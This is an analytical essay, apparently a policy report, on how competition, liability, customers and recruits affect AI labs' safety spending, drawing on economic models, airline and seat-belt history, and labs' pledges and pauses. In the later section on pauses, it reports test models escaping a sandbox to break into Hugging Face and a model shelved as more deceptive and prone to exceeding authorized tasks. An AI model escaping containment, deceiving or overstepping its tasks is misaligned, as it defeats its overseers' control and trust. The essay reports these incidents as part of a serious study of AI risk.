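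The direction of the result is more robust than its size. In Gan's main version, adding a lab raises the right-hand side of the racing condition whatever the values of r, κ and the prize. But this increases danger only if AI becomes safer with time. If labs learned nothing from safety research, going slower would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

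The racing condition also divides a fixed total hazard among the labs, so each of six labs is half as dangerous as each of three. This helps isolate incentives, but in reality adding a seventh lab is unlikely to make the other six less dangerous. Gan therefore tries a version in which each lab brings its own fixed hazard. The level of V at which labs stop speeding up is then 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, an extra lab makes the others slightly less eager to race, because each is less likely to win the prize. The total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

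The argument also assumes that a merged lab will put the resources it saves on speed into safety. In Gan's model, safety research stays at 5% of computing power regardless of competition. When Gan raises it to 25% for every lab, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%, because the labs respond by racing faster. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose how to divide their resources, but only between speed and safety. A real monopolist could also pay its shareholders or do less, as AT&T did with magnetic recording.

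A merger might reduce reliability work, since *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead labs to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. Any gain in catastrophe prevention would depend on how the surviving firms used their greater freedom from competitive pressure.

Foreign rivals are a bigger problem for the argument, because American regulators could allow American labs to merge but Chinese labs would still be in the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that countries may also face a choice between speed and safety, especially if they think others are not taking similar precautions. If a single American lab faced an equally advanced Chinese one, Gan's two-lab case, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, would be a better guide than the common rule, with a 6% chance. The American lead over China makes the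 comparison less bleak, but a merged lab could slow down only while that lead lasted.

Concentration also creates two dangers that these models leave out. First, a company with a decisive lead in AI might use its economic dominance to gain control of a government. Second, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition*, if hospitals and banks rely on a few AI systems, a fault in one system could disrupt many of these institutions at once. Fewer labs would make that more likely, even if each lab were more careful.

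### The case for several developers

Danger adds up across labs in Gan's model, but *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes an unknown threshold beyond which AI causes a catastrophe. Only the most reckless lab then matters for the risk, because it is the one that might cross the threshold. Each lab chooses how far to loosen its restraints, and loosening them makes its AI more competitive.

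A single developer takes no risk in this model, because it wins the prize anyway. With two or more, every lab matches the most reckless one, since a lab more careful than its rivals loses customers without making the world any safer. Recklessness is highest with two labs and falls as more enter, provided the prize is worth no more than a lab would lose in a catastrophe.

Labs take less risk when they have more rivals because a catastrophe is just as bad for a lab however many others it destroys, while a small step ahead is less likely to win the prize against many rivals than against one. Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of what a lab would lose in a catastrophe, and loosening restraints by 10% improves a lab's odds against each rival by a third. The chance of catastrophe is then 6.7% with two labs, 6.1% with three and about 4% with six.

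Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper in which more firms make the race riskier. The results differ because the papers make different assumptions, and one that matters is how the dangers from each lab combine. Polborn's threshold suits a flaw in a method that all the labs use, because the first lab to push the method too far would cause a disaster for everyone. Adding up the hazards suits dangers such as model theft, because every lab that has a model is another target. AI involves both kinds of danger, so one more lab could raise or lower the overall risk.

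Having several labs may also help people discover what is safe. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it privately first. A release shows everyone whether that system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Firms can therefore learn from each other's mistakes, but sometimes they rely on this too much, and each waits for the other to try first.

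Variety among AI systems makes a race less likely in this model. If two systems are likely to be both safe or both unsafe, a lab with a safe system will probably face a rival that has one too, so it gains more from being first. If the systems are very different, the lab has a better chance of having the market to itself and less reason to hurry. The model therefore favors developers with different approaches, not just more developers. Choi and colleagues note that most language systems now derive from a small set of underlying models and may share their flaws, so six labs may offer much less variety than one would expect from six.

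The best argument for several developers is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. A monopolist that chose the wrong method would have no competitor to prove it wrong, and outsiders would have no other method to compare with its own. If four labs each try a different safety method, and each method has an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 94%, compared with 50% for a single lab that tries only one.

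But variety in research makes everyone safer only if the labs find out which method works and all adopt it before they deploy anything dangerous. If they race, and each deploys its own system without waiting, the chance that all four are safe is only 6%. The labs can also learn from a rival's failure, but only if the failure is small enough to survive.

A merger that leaves two or three labs would give up some of this variety for an uncertain gain. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe with two racing labs is 53%. In Polborn's, two is the worst number of labs to have, and in Tan's, players rush regardless of how many rivals they have. Risk falls substantially only when a single decision sets every lab's pace. A monopoly would achieve that, but so would a common rule, which would also leave several labs to check one another's work.

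## Safety as a product feature and a liability

A lab may have reasons to be careful even without a rule that binds all labs. Customers may pay more for a safer product, courts may make the lab pay for harm, and researchers may prefer a careful employer. How strong these reasons are depends partly on how large and rich the lab is.

### The marginal buyer

Reliability work is profitable only if a lab can charge for it. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed that a monopolist sets quality to suit its marginal buyer, the customer who would stop buying first if the price rose. Other customers may value quality much more or much less, but the price doesn't reflect this because they would buy anyway.

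Suppose one lab is the only seller of an AI model, has two customers, and must charge them the same price. A hospital would pay up to $60 a month for the model and a game studio up to $50. The lab charges $50 and earns $100 a month, since at $60 it would lose the studio. It could add a safety check that costs it $15 a month in total. The check is worth $30 a month to the hospital but only $5 to the studio, so the lab can raise its price only to $55 without losing the studio. That brings in $10 more a month, which is less than the check costs, so the lab leaves it out even though it is worth $35 a month to the two customers combined.

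A monopolist can also supply too much safety. Suppose the check is worth $10 to the studio and nothing to the hospital, which already checks the model's answers itself. With the check, the lab can charge both customers $60 and earn $20 more. That exceeds the check's $15 cost, so the lab adds it, even though it is worth only $10 to the two customers combined.

A lab is therefore likely to invest too little in safety if its marginal customers are casual users who find caution annoying, and it may invest too much if they are banks that haven't yet decided whether to trust AI. The problem shrinks if the lab can charge each customer a different price, as it often can in contracts with large companies. A regulator who wanted to correct the level of investment would need to know what safety is worth to the average customer, which can't be inferred from prices.

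### Tsoy's model of a provider and its customers

Many people use AI models through another company's product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it might give a traveler bad legal advice about a canceled booking. If it does, the agency, not the provider, loses its reputation or pays a penalty.

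The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can then add its own safety training, using data that suits its business better than the provider's does. Finally, the agencies compete for travelers.

An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the other agencies. Because it ignores their losses, it invests more in safety than the agencies would jointly choose. Business stealing therefore leads to more safety work here, whereas in Gan's model it makes labs race.

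Tsoy's formulas show how large the effect can be. Suppose five agencies have moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. If the agencies do part of the training themselves, each aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximize the industry's profit. That is still about 3% less than would be best for the industry and its customers together, even before counting the harm that accidents do to customers.

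However, more competitors don't always lead to more safety. Each agency sells less in a crowded market, so it gains less from lower costs. Under the same assumptions, an agency with four rivals aims for about 17% less safety data than an agency with one rival.

The provider may invest too little because it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement costs $30 million and is worth $10 million to each of five agencies. If the provider can bargain for half of that value, it would collect only $25 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. The agencies would be better off paying the missing $5 million between them, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided what to spend. If seven agencies benefited from the same improvement, the provider would collect $35 million and go ahead. A large provider therefore has more reason to invest, since it has more paying customers.

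A provider also invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it profits from a markup on each token, which makes the agencies use the model less. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by the token.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the agencies' chatbots has no effect if they already meet it. A stricter standard raises safety, and the provider does at least as much safety work as before. If the standard applies to the provider's model instead, the agencies may do less training themselves, but total safety doesn't fall. Very strict rules can make the agencies give up on AI or drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents increase safety investment but reduce profits. Subsidies increase both investment and profits at the public's expense, and a subsidy to the provider could help correct its underinvestment.

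Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, and its favorable result about competition probably doesn't extend to them. A travel agency has a reason to pay for a reliable chatbot, because it suffers when the chatbot misleads a customer. It has no similar reason to pay for protecting the provider's AI model from thieves who might use it to attack a power grid.

### Deep pockets

A rich firm has more to lose from a lawsuit. Suppose an accident would do $50 billion of damage, and a $400 million testing program would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The program prevents $500 million of expected damage. A lab with $100 billion in assets would have to pay for all the damage, so it runs the program. A lab with $10 billion would go bankrupt after paying a fifth of the damage. The program saves this lab only 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so it skips the tests.

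Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzes firms that, like the second lab, can't pay for all the harm they might do. A firm with very few assets takes no care, and above a certain point its care rises with its assets. Such firms also enter businesses they should stay out of. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

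This supports the case for rich incumbents, but only for harms they could pay for. The table shows the most a lab would spend to reduce the chance of a disaster by one percentage point if liability were its only concern.

| Lab's assets | Accident costing $50 billion | Catastrophe costing $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
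| $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Enough to pay for everything | $0.5 billion | $100 billion |

A lab with $50 billion is as careful about the smaller accident as one with $1 trillion. But even the trillion-dollar lab would refuse to spend $11 billion on a program to prevent the catastrophe, though the program would be worth $100 billion to the public. It would still spend 100 times as much as the smallest lab, but no company is rich enough for liability alone to give it enough reason to prevent the catastrophe.

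A lab's assets may also shrink just when victims need them. Much of an AI company's value is the profit investors expect it to make, and a disaster could wipe that out. Some of the money Anthropic can draw on is credit, which lenders might withhold after a catastrophe.

Whether a lab runs safety tests also depends on the liability rule. The example above assumes strict liability, under which the lab pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a lab has $25 billion and proper care requires the $400 million testing program. Under strict liability, the program saves the lab $250 million, so it skips the tests. Under negligence, the program removes its liability completely, which saves 2% of $25 billion, or $500 million, so it runs them. Negligence creates this incentive only if a court can tell what proper care is, which is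 difficult when engineers disagree.

Shavell also considers compulsory insurance. A firm that has to insure against the full damage pays for the risk through its premiums, and it takes proper care if the insurer can see how careful it is. If the insurer can't, insurance may make the firm less careful. A utility with $200 million of its own money at stake might train its operators well, but a $1 billion policy could make that expense seem unnecessary. An insurer would probably find it easier to inspect a lab's locks than to judge whether its training methods produce honest models.

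Direct safety regulation doesn't depend on how much a firm can pay, but the regulator has to know which precautions to require.

### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also spread good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Once a lab publishes its safety techniques, other companies can adopt them. Responsible practices attract talented people and push rivals to adopt similar ones, and detailed public accounts of the risks help society oversee the industry. Amodei says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

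Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The logic holds if good researchers are scarce and care about the practice. Suppose a practice costs a lab $100 million a year and attracts 20 researchers from its only rival, each worth $10 million a year. The lab gains a net $100 million and the rival loses $200 million. If the rival can win its researchers back by spending $100 million on the same practice, it will. Both labs then have their original staff and a practice that neither would have paid for without competition for researchers. If either lab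 dropped the practice, it would lose researchers to the other.

The evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's own account, which makes his own company look good. Job candidates may also give a principled reason for a choice they made partly for money. A rival can show interest in a practice without changing much, or copy only the part candidates ask about.

Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull the others along harder, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record, including revenue it gave up, justifies the strategy overall. That judgment depends on comparing the present risk with the risk in a world without Anthropic, and nobody can measure the second. A lab that makes every rival somewhat more careful could still increase the danger if it also leaves them all with much less time.

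### What customers and recruits can observe

Neither customers nor recruits can reward safety that they can't observe. The table gives a rough judgment for four kinds of work.

| Safety work | What customers can observe | What recruits can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing everyday errors | A great deal, by using the product | A great deal |
| Protecting a model from theft | Little until someone steals it | Little before they join |
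| Testing for dangerous abilities or deception | What the lab publishes | What the lab publishes, and who does the work |
| Shared safety research | Published papers, which few customers read | Published papers, which many can judge |

Customers mostly reward reliability. Recruits can see more than customers can, so they probably give a lab more reason to publish safety research, which competition would otherwise discourage. But recruits can't easily find out whether a worrying test result would stop a profitable release. Employees sometimes can, so outsiders may learn more from resignations than from accepted job offers.

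Air travelers have a similar problem, because they can't judge an airline's maintenance before they fly. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) reviews research on how customers and investors respond to crashes. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979, other airlines that flew DC-10s gained market share. One study found that a crash reduced an airline's stock market value by only about 1% on average. Another found a loss of about 2.5% when the airline seemed to be at fault. These losses are much smaller than the cost to society, and a company may not lose many customers even after a deadly and highly visible failure.

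### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether more profitable airlines have fewer accidents, using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, so that a low margin couldn't be the result of the accidents being counted. Rose used a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events, and controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan operations, and changes over time.

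An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had about 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The main estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the explanation that some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety.

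The effect came mainly from the smaller airlines, and profit had no clear effect on accidents at the six largest. The accident data were too sparse to confirm this difference, but reports of less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986 showed one. Small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of margin, while large airlines reported more incidents when their profits were higher. Rose suggests the difference may arise because large airlines can raise money more easily or because regulators watch them more closely.

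If AI is similar, profits might make a struggling lab safer without making Alphabet any safer. But a later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, summarized by BYU, found that airlines were safest when their profits were either far above or far below their targets. Firms may therefore be most tempted to cut corners when they have almost reached their targets. This can happen to a rich lab too, for example just before it reports quarterly results.

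Stamolampros studied American airlines from 1990 to 2014 and found that a 10% rise in fuel prices led to 8% to 9% more accidents and serious incidents three months later. Violations of workplace safety rules also rose with fuel prices, which suggests that managers were saving money on safety. There was weak evidence that accidents fell somewhat when the market became more concentrated.

More competition didn't make flying more dangerous either. The United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes after 1978, which let new competitors in. Fatal accidents averaged 6.3 a year before deregulation and 3.8 a year afterward, according to the Cato Institute's *Airline Safety Debate*. Aircraft had been getting safer for decades, so the improvement shouldn't be credited to deregulation. The government also kept its safety rules, and competition might have made flying more dangerous without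 them.

### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Three companies sold about 95% of new American cars in 1955. General Motors (GM) had 51% of the market, Ford 28% and Chrysler 17%. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, describes what happened when Ford tried to compete on safety.

Ford had compared accidents involving 81 cars with seat belts and 81 similar cars without them, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60%. Its 1956 models, which went on sale in September 1955, had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the force of a crash. Seat belts and a padded dashboard were optional. Ford set aside a third of its nearly $22 million advertising budget to promote safety.

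GM opposed seat belts. Its safety engineer had led an industry committee that declared them unnecessary for safe driving, but Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the industry never released it. After Ford's campaign began, GM started to offer belts as an option too. For a few months this was a race to the top, which a challenger had started despite the market leader's resistance.

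One in seven Ford buyers ordered seat belts, far more than the company expected. Selling them as an option also avoided Spence's problem, because Ford could charge the buyers who wanted belts without losing the rest. But buyers couldn't judge the quality of the belts. When the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, 26 failed, including belts GM offered on Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

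In late January 1956, Ford's management ordered its advertisers to play down safety and promote speed and style instead. Executives attributed the change to poor sales, and the industry concluded that safety didn't sell. Ronan disputes this. Ford's sales fell by 25.5% that year, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Chevrolet had also restyled its cars, while Ford had hardly changed its own. Critics including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader believed that GM had put pressure on Ford through former GM executives working at Ford.

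GM had a commercial reason to object. It thought talk of crashes would discourage people from driving, and with half the market, it would bear about half of any fall in total sales. Ford would bear little more than a quarter and could hope to win customers from GM. A dominant firm may therefore have the least to gain from advertising a danger its whole industry shares. This weakens Amodei's point about leaders, because a leader that dislikes a safety practice can use the same influence to hold others back.

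Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat delayed action on car safety by almost a decade. By 1965 road accidents were killing about 49,000 Americans a year, according to the University of Delaware Library. The Senate then voted 76 to 0, and the House 365 to 0, for a law that set safety standards for every carmaker, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). President Johnson signed it on September 9, 1966.

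## What laboratories have promised and spent on safety

AI labs' safety efforts are harder to measure than Ford's safety campaign, which historians can measure by its advertising budget and the share of buyers who ordered seat belts. Most of the labs' work happens inside the companies, and their published figures cover different things.

### Figures that don't match

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI used about 12%. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September to give outsiders a better view of what labs are doing.

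The figure covers one week and relies on rough labels for what each job was for. It may also understate the company's effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to Anthropic (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). A large team studying a finished model may need fewer chips than a small team training a new one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he gives no number.

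*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's prospectus that allow a rough conversion into dollars. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of the year were for paying customers. If the other 73% all went to research, 6% of it would be about $240 million a quarter, or 4% of the total. The true figure is probably lower, since free users and the company's own staff use some of that 73%. The estimate also leaves out salaries.

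OpenAI has reported that its new system for monitoring its riskiest research adds about 20% to the computing power that research needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The increase applies only to the monitored research. If that research used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring it would add only 2% to the company's total.

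| Lab | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% | Computing power the company had secured by then, promised over four years |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 20% | Extra computing power for the research it monitors |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | About 6% | Safety's share of research computing power in one week |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | More than 100 people | Staff moving to safety and security work |

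Labs also have to decide what counts as safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes precautions at every stage, from isolating models during research to monitoring them after release. Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. In August 2026 it analyzed more than a billion of their decisions and found that its system had blocked about 0.002% of the actions. A lab that counts monitoring as safety work will report spending a larger share of its resources on safety than a lab that does the same monitoring but treats it as an ordinary running cost.

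Publication counts don't reliably measure how much of a lab's work goes to safety. In a discussion of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, one critic objects that labs publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable. Safety may therefore make up a much larger share of a lab's papers than of its work. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers safety's share of its papers.

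In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded the leading AI companies. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI, which makes the Grok models, a D. The grades don't measure spending or staffing. They cover published policies and disclosure as well as safety work, so a secretive company could get a lower grade than its safety work deserves.

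### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over four years.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because the words "to date" limited it to a share of the computing power the company had in 2023, excluding later purchases. If a lab's computing power doubles every six months, a fixed block that starts at 20% of the total falls to 5% after a year and 1.25% after two.

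OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently never received the share of computing power it was promised. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never provided the promised share.

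These accounts come largely from people who had fallen out with the company, but the pattern they describe is to be expected when chips are scarce. The team's research would mainly have benefited outsiders and other labs, while the company could use the same chips to train a product or serve paying customers. OpenAI was well ahead of its rivals when it made the promise, so lack of time is a poor excuse. The promise also included no way for outsiders to check whether the company was keeping it.

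### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its written policy on dangerous capabilities. A clause added in April 2025 lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the real-world danger has changed, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly announce that it is relaxing them and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

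The clause is reasonable if a second dangerous system adds little to the danger of the first. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model, refusing to give the same instructions protects few people. The argument is much weaker for theft or loss of control, because each additional system can be stolen or escape.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far standards can fall, but that limit depends on the least careful lab's safeguards. Suppose two labs have safeguards rated 9 out of 10, and a third releases a dangerous system with safeguards rated 3. If both careful labs had such a clause, each could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI would also have to show that the change added little risk, but it would judge that itself.

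Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The company had promised never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. According to Frontier Voices' *Competition*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that with AI advancing so fast, it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

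The new policy still provides for delaying a model that could cause a catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. This condition matches the prediction from models of secure leads that a lab can be careful only when it is far enough ahead. Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant. If "significant" means more than a few months, the promise to delay would rarely apply, because American labs are rarely further apart than that.

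Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called the change a shift into "triage mode" and warned that danger could build up gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. The best defense of the change is that a lab that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic repeated this argument in June 2026, when it declined to call for an immediate pause by a single lab, according to Quartz (2026). A looser promise can also do some good if other labs copy the practices behind it and governments later require them.

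Under competitive pressure, Anthropic gave up a promise about catastrophic risk, but it kept other limits on how customers use its models even though this hurt it commercially. In the same month, the US Department of War blacklisted the company because it would not drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Frontier Voices. OpenAI made its own deal with the department that week.

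### Pauses, shelved models and moved staff

Labs have also slowed down when their written policies might have let them continue. The clearest cases come from the second half of 2026.

In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own framework. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

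In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers probably waited only weeks longer for a new model.

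Anthropic took its largest set of voluntary measures on November 30. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. Anthropic plans to use the time to protect the models' weights from theft and improve their alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

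Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause as an effort to let safety measures keep up with development. The pause will last until the company has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it sometimes delayed releases or limited who could use a model at first.

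| Action | What the lab gave up |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks of training on its newest models |
| OpenAI holds its largest training run, August | An open-ended delay |
| OpenAI monitors its riskiest research, August | About 20% more computing power for that research |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A release planned for October |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks |
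| Anthropic pauses general releases, November | Some launches came later |
| Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, November | 14 days per model |
| Anthropic moves technical staff to safety and security, November | More than 100 people, after dozens in earlier months |

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are so close together. In early December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind Anthropic. Six weeks is about 45% of that gap, and closed rivals may be closer, which would make it a larger share of Anthropic's lead.

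The financial cost is harder to judge. Anthropic keeps selling its existing models during the delay, so it loses only the extra revenue the next one would have brought in. If that were 10% of its present revenue, a six-week delay would cost about $800 million. The company would recover part of this by using the idle chips to serve paying customers, since demand for its models has exceeded its computing capacity. Protecting the weights is partly in its own interest, because a thief could sell or copy its most valuable asset.

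The staff transfers may be the biggest sacrifice, because they include several of Anthropic's most senior capabilities leads, and a lab can't replace such people as easily as it can rent chips. But nobody can say how much capability research will slow without knowing the size of the teams they left.

Mills argued in September that stock market listings would push labs toward speed, because listed labs would need ever better models to justify their valuations. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. This is mild evidence against the argument, though the company already had its investors' money and the investors had had little time to object.

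Most of these actions are known only because the labs announced them. Outside inspectors might make them easier to check. In November OpenAI began to admit assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the conflict-of-interest rules for this work. Anthropic has also admitted outside evaluators.

### What a larger share could buy

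The figures above don't show whether 6% is enough, or how much safer AI would be at 15%. Gan's model of computing power gives an answer that depends on its assumptions. It uses the same 18-month takeoff scenario as Gan's model of racing labs, with a 75% chance that people lose control of AI, but it covers one regulated lab. The lab uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

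Safety research builds up knowledge, and knowledge makes every later month less dangerous. If *s* is the percentage of computing power that goes to safety, the speed of learning relative to the starting point is

½ + ½√(*s*/5)

The first half represents what a lab learns without setting aside computing power, for example by studying the models it has already released. The other half depends on the share of computing power set aside, with diminishing returns. Quadrupling that share from 5% to 20% doubles this half, so the lab learns 50% faster overall.

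If a regulator raised the safety share from 5% to 14.8% and took the whole increase from customers, learning would be 36% faster. A month of safety research would then reduce later danger by about 11% instead of 8%, and a year of it by 75% instead of 64%. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period would fall from 75% to 58%.

Customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff period. This loss is smaller than the 22% cut in their computing power because Gan assumes they give up the least valuable uses first.

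Timing matters almost as much as the amount. For the same loss to customers, the best schedule Gan finds lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%. It puts more than a third of computing power into safety at the start and reduces the share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the later danger. Diverting computing power early also takes less away from customers, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

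| Value of services customers lose | Constant safety share, customers pay | Best timing, customers pay | Best timing, capability research may also pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 58% | 51% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 41% | 36% | 34% |
| 69.1% | 31% | 30% | 21% |

The table shows the chance of catastrophe, assuming customers can use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff period. Nearly all the computing power for a modest increase in safety work can come from customers' share. A very large increase would leave customers with so little that slowing capability research becomes the better way to free up computing power.

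### Customers or capability research

Taking chips from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. But it also prolongs the lab's exposure to danger at each level, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the lab will free when it finishes its research.

Whether a lab should take computing power from customers or from research therefore depends on how useful those chips will be to customers. If customers can use all of them immediately, taking computing power from customers today removes about 35% more danger per unit of lost service than taking it from research. If customers can use none of them, perhaps because chips set up for training are poorly suited to serving customers, taking it from research removes about 32% more. The two options are equally good if customers end up with 63.5% of the lab's computing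 power.

The answer also depends on how much of its computing power a lab already uses for research. Gan assumes that research has diminishing returns too, so a lab with a large research share can give up a percentage point with little delay. Above a research share of 64%, capability research is the better source regardless of how useful the freed chips would be.

Anthropic's research share of computing costs may be above 64%. At least 62% of its computing costs in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety work there should come from slowing capability research. But both figures include free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025, so a company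 can move from one side of that level to the other within a year.

Anthropic's actions in November took staff and time from capability research, which is consistent with Gan's rule. OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for its new monitoring, but they may still be worse off, because the monitoring uses chips that could otherwise serve them.

The percentages are much less certain than the reasoning, because the 75% and the returns to safety research are both assumptions. If the danger at full speed is 25%, the best customer-funded schedule lowers it to 14%, and the advice on who should pay stays the same. Another assumption is that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research, though some work is both.

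The model's largest omission is competition. The regulator fixes the lab's research share as well as its safety share, so the lab doesn't respond to a larger safety share by racing harder. The labs in Gan's racing model did race harder, which cancelled part of the benefit. A spending requirement that doesn't limit speed could therefore improve safety less than expected.

### Whether market position explains the difference

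Alphabet and Meta are richer than OpenAI, which loses money, and Anthropic, which had far less revenue, but both scored lower in the 2025 grades. This suggests that wealth doesn't make labs careful. Alphabet's lab, Google DeepMind, also gives little sign of wanting to slow the use of AI to improve AI. The day before Anthropic announced its waiting period, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

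Technical rank fits the evidence a little better. Anthropic leads and has announced the most detailed set of voluntary measures, while Meta reached the frontier late and has a poor grade. But OpenAI paused training and shelved a model when it was behind Anthropic.

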